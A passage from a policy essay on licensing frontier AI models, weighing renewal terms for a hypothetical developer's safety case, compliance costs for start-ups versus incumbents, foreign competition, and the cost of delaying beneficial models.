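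The commission also has to decide how long the original proof of safety remains valid. An open-ended approval would either leave critics to prove a new risk, as with Santos's pipeline, or depend on the regulator to reopen the case, as with chlorpyrifos. A licence that expires avoids both problems, because Tarn has to apply again if it wants to continue.

A fixed term of six months would suit Larch's public service, but some changes need review sooner. Tarn should have to renew the affected part of its case whenever it retrains the model, gives it powerful new tools or discovers a serious incident. ARI would require quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and notice of any material change within four business days. Rewriting the whole case every month would risk producing the kind of paperwork that failed on the Nimrod, so Tarn should update only what has changed.

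### Incumbents, foreign rivals and the cost of delay

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked fearful legislation that entrenched incumbents and suppressed experiments. Leading AI companies' support for regulation adds to the suspicion that it would entrench them too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

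Suppose a safety case costs $20 million. That is 2.5% of what Tarn spent training Larch, but 40% of a start-up's $50 million training budget. ARI's plan would exempt the start-up, which answers much of the objection, but a company that had just reached the $100 million threshold would still pay 20% of its training budget. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends lighter duties by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised risk assessments and staged releases. But then the duties would cost the largest companies least, which is what critics of incumbents fear. Developers that publish their weights would also find it harder to get approval than those that keep models on their own servers. The government could reduce the cost by offering standard tests and secure laboratories to every applicant, but large companies would keep some advantage.

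Foreign competition is harder to deal with, because if the commission refuses Larch, a developer abroad may release a similar model a few months later. Refusal can still be worthwhile. If there is a 60% chance that the foreign model would bring the same harms and benefits anyway, refusing Larch prevents only 40% of the expected harm, but it also deprives people of only 40% of the expected benefit. *B* and *H* shrink by the same proportion, so the ceiling stays the same. The case for approving Larch is stronger if the foreign model would bring the harm without the benefit, for example because it had weaker safeguards.

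A national licence can cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, as REACH covers importers, but it cannot control someone who publishes model weights from another country. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution requires states to cooperate against such threats, and they cite the MOX order on sharing information about the Sellafield plant. But that order applied to two countries that had a treaty and a tribunal, and no international body can license frontier AI.

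Delaying a frontier model can also cost far more than delaying a suburban antenna or a salmon farm. If Larch would speed up the search for new medicines, a six-month wait might cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, and the separate ceiling for an epidemic would rise from 1% to about 9%. The commission would then have to accept much more risk or find a way to deliver some of the benefit sooner. It could let drug laboratories use Larch under supervision while it examined the public release, though patients and businesses that needed the public version would still have to wait.
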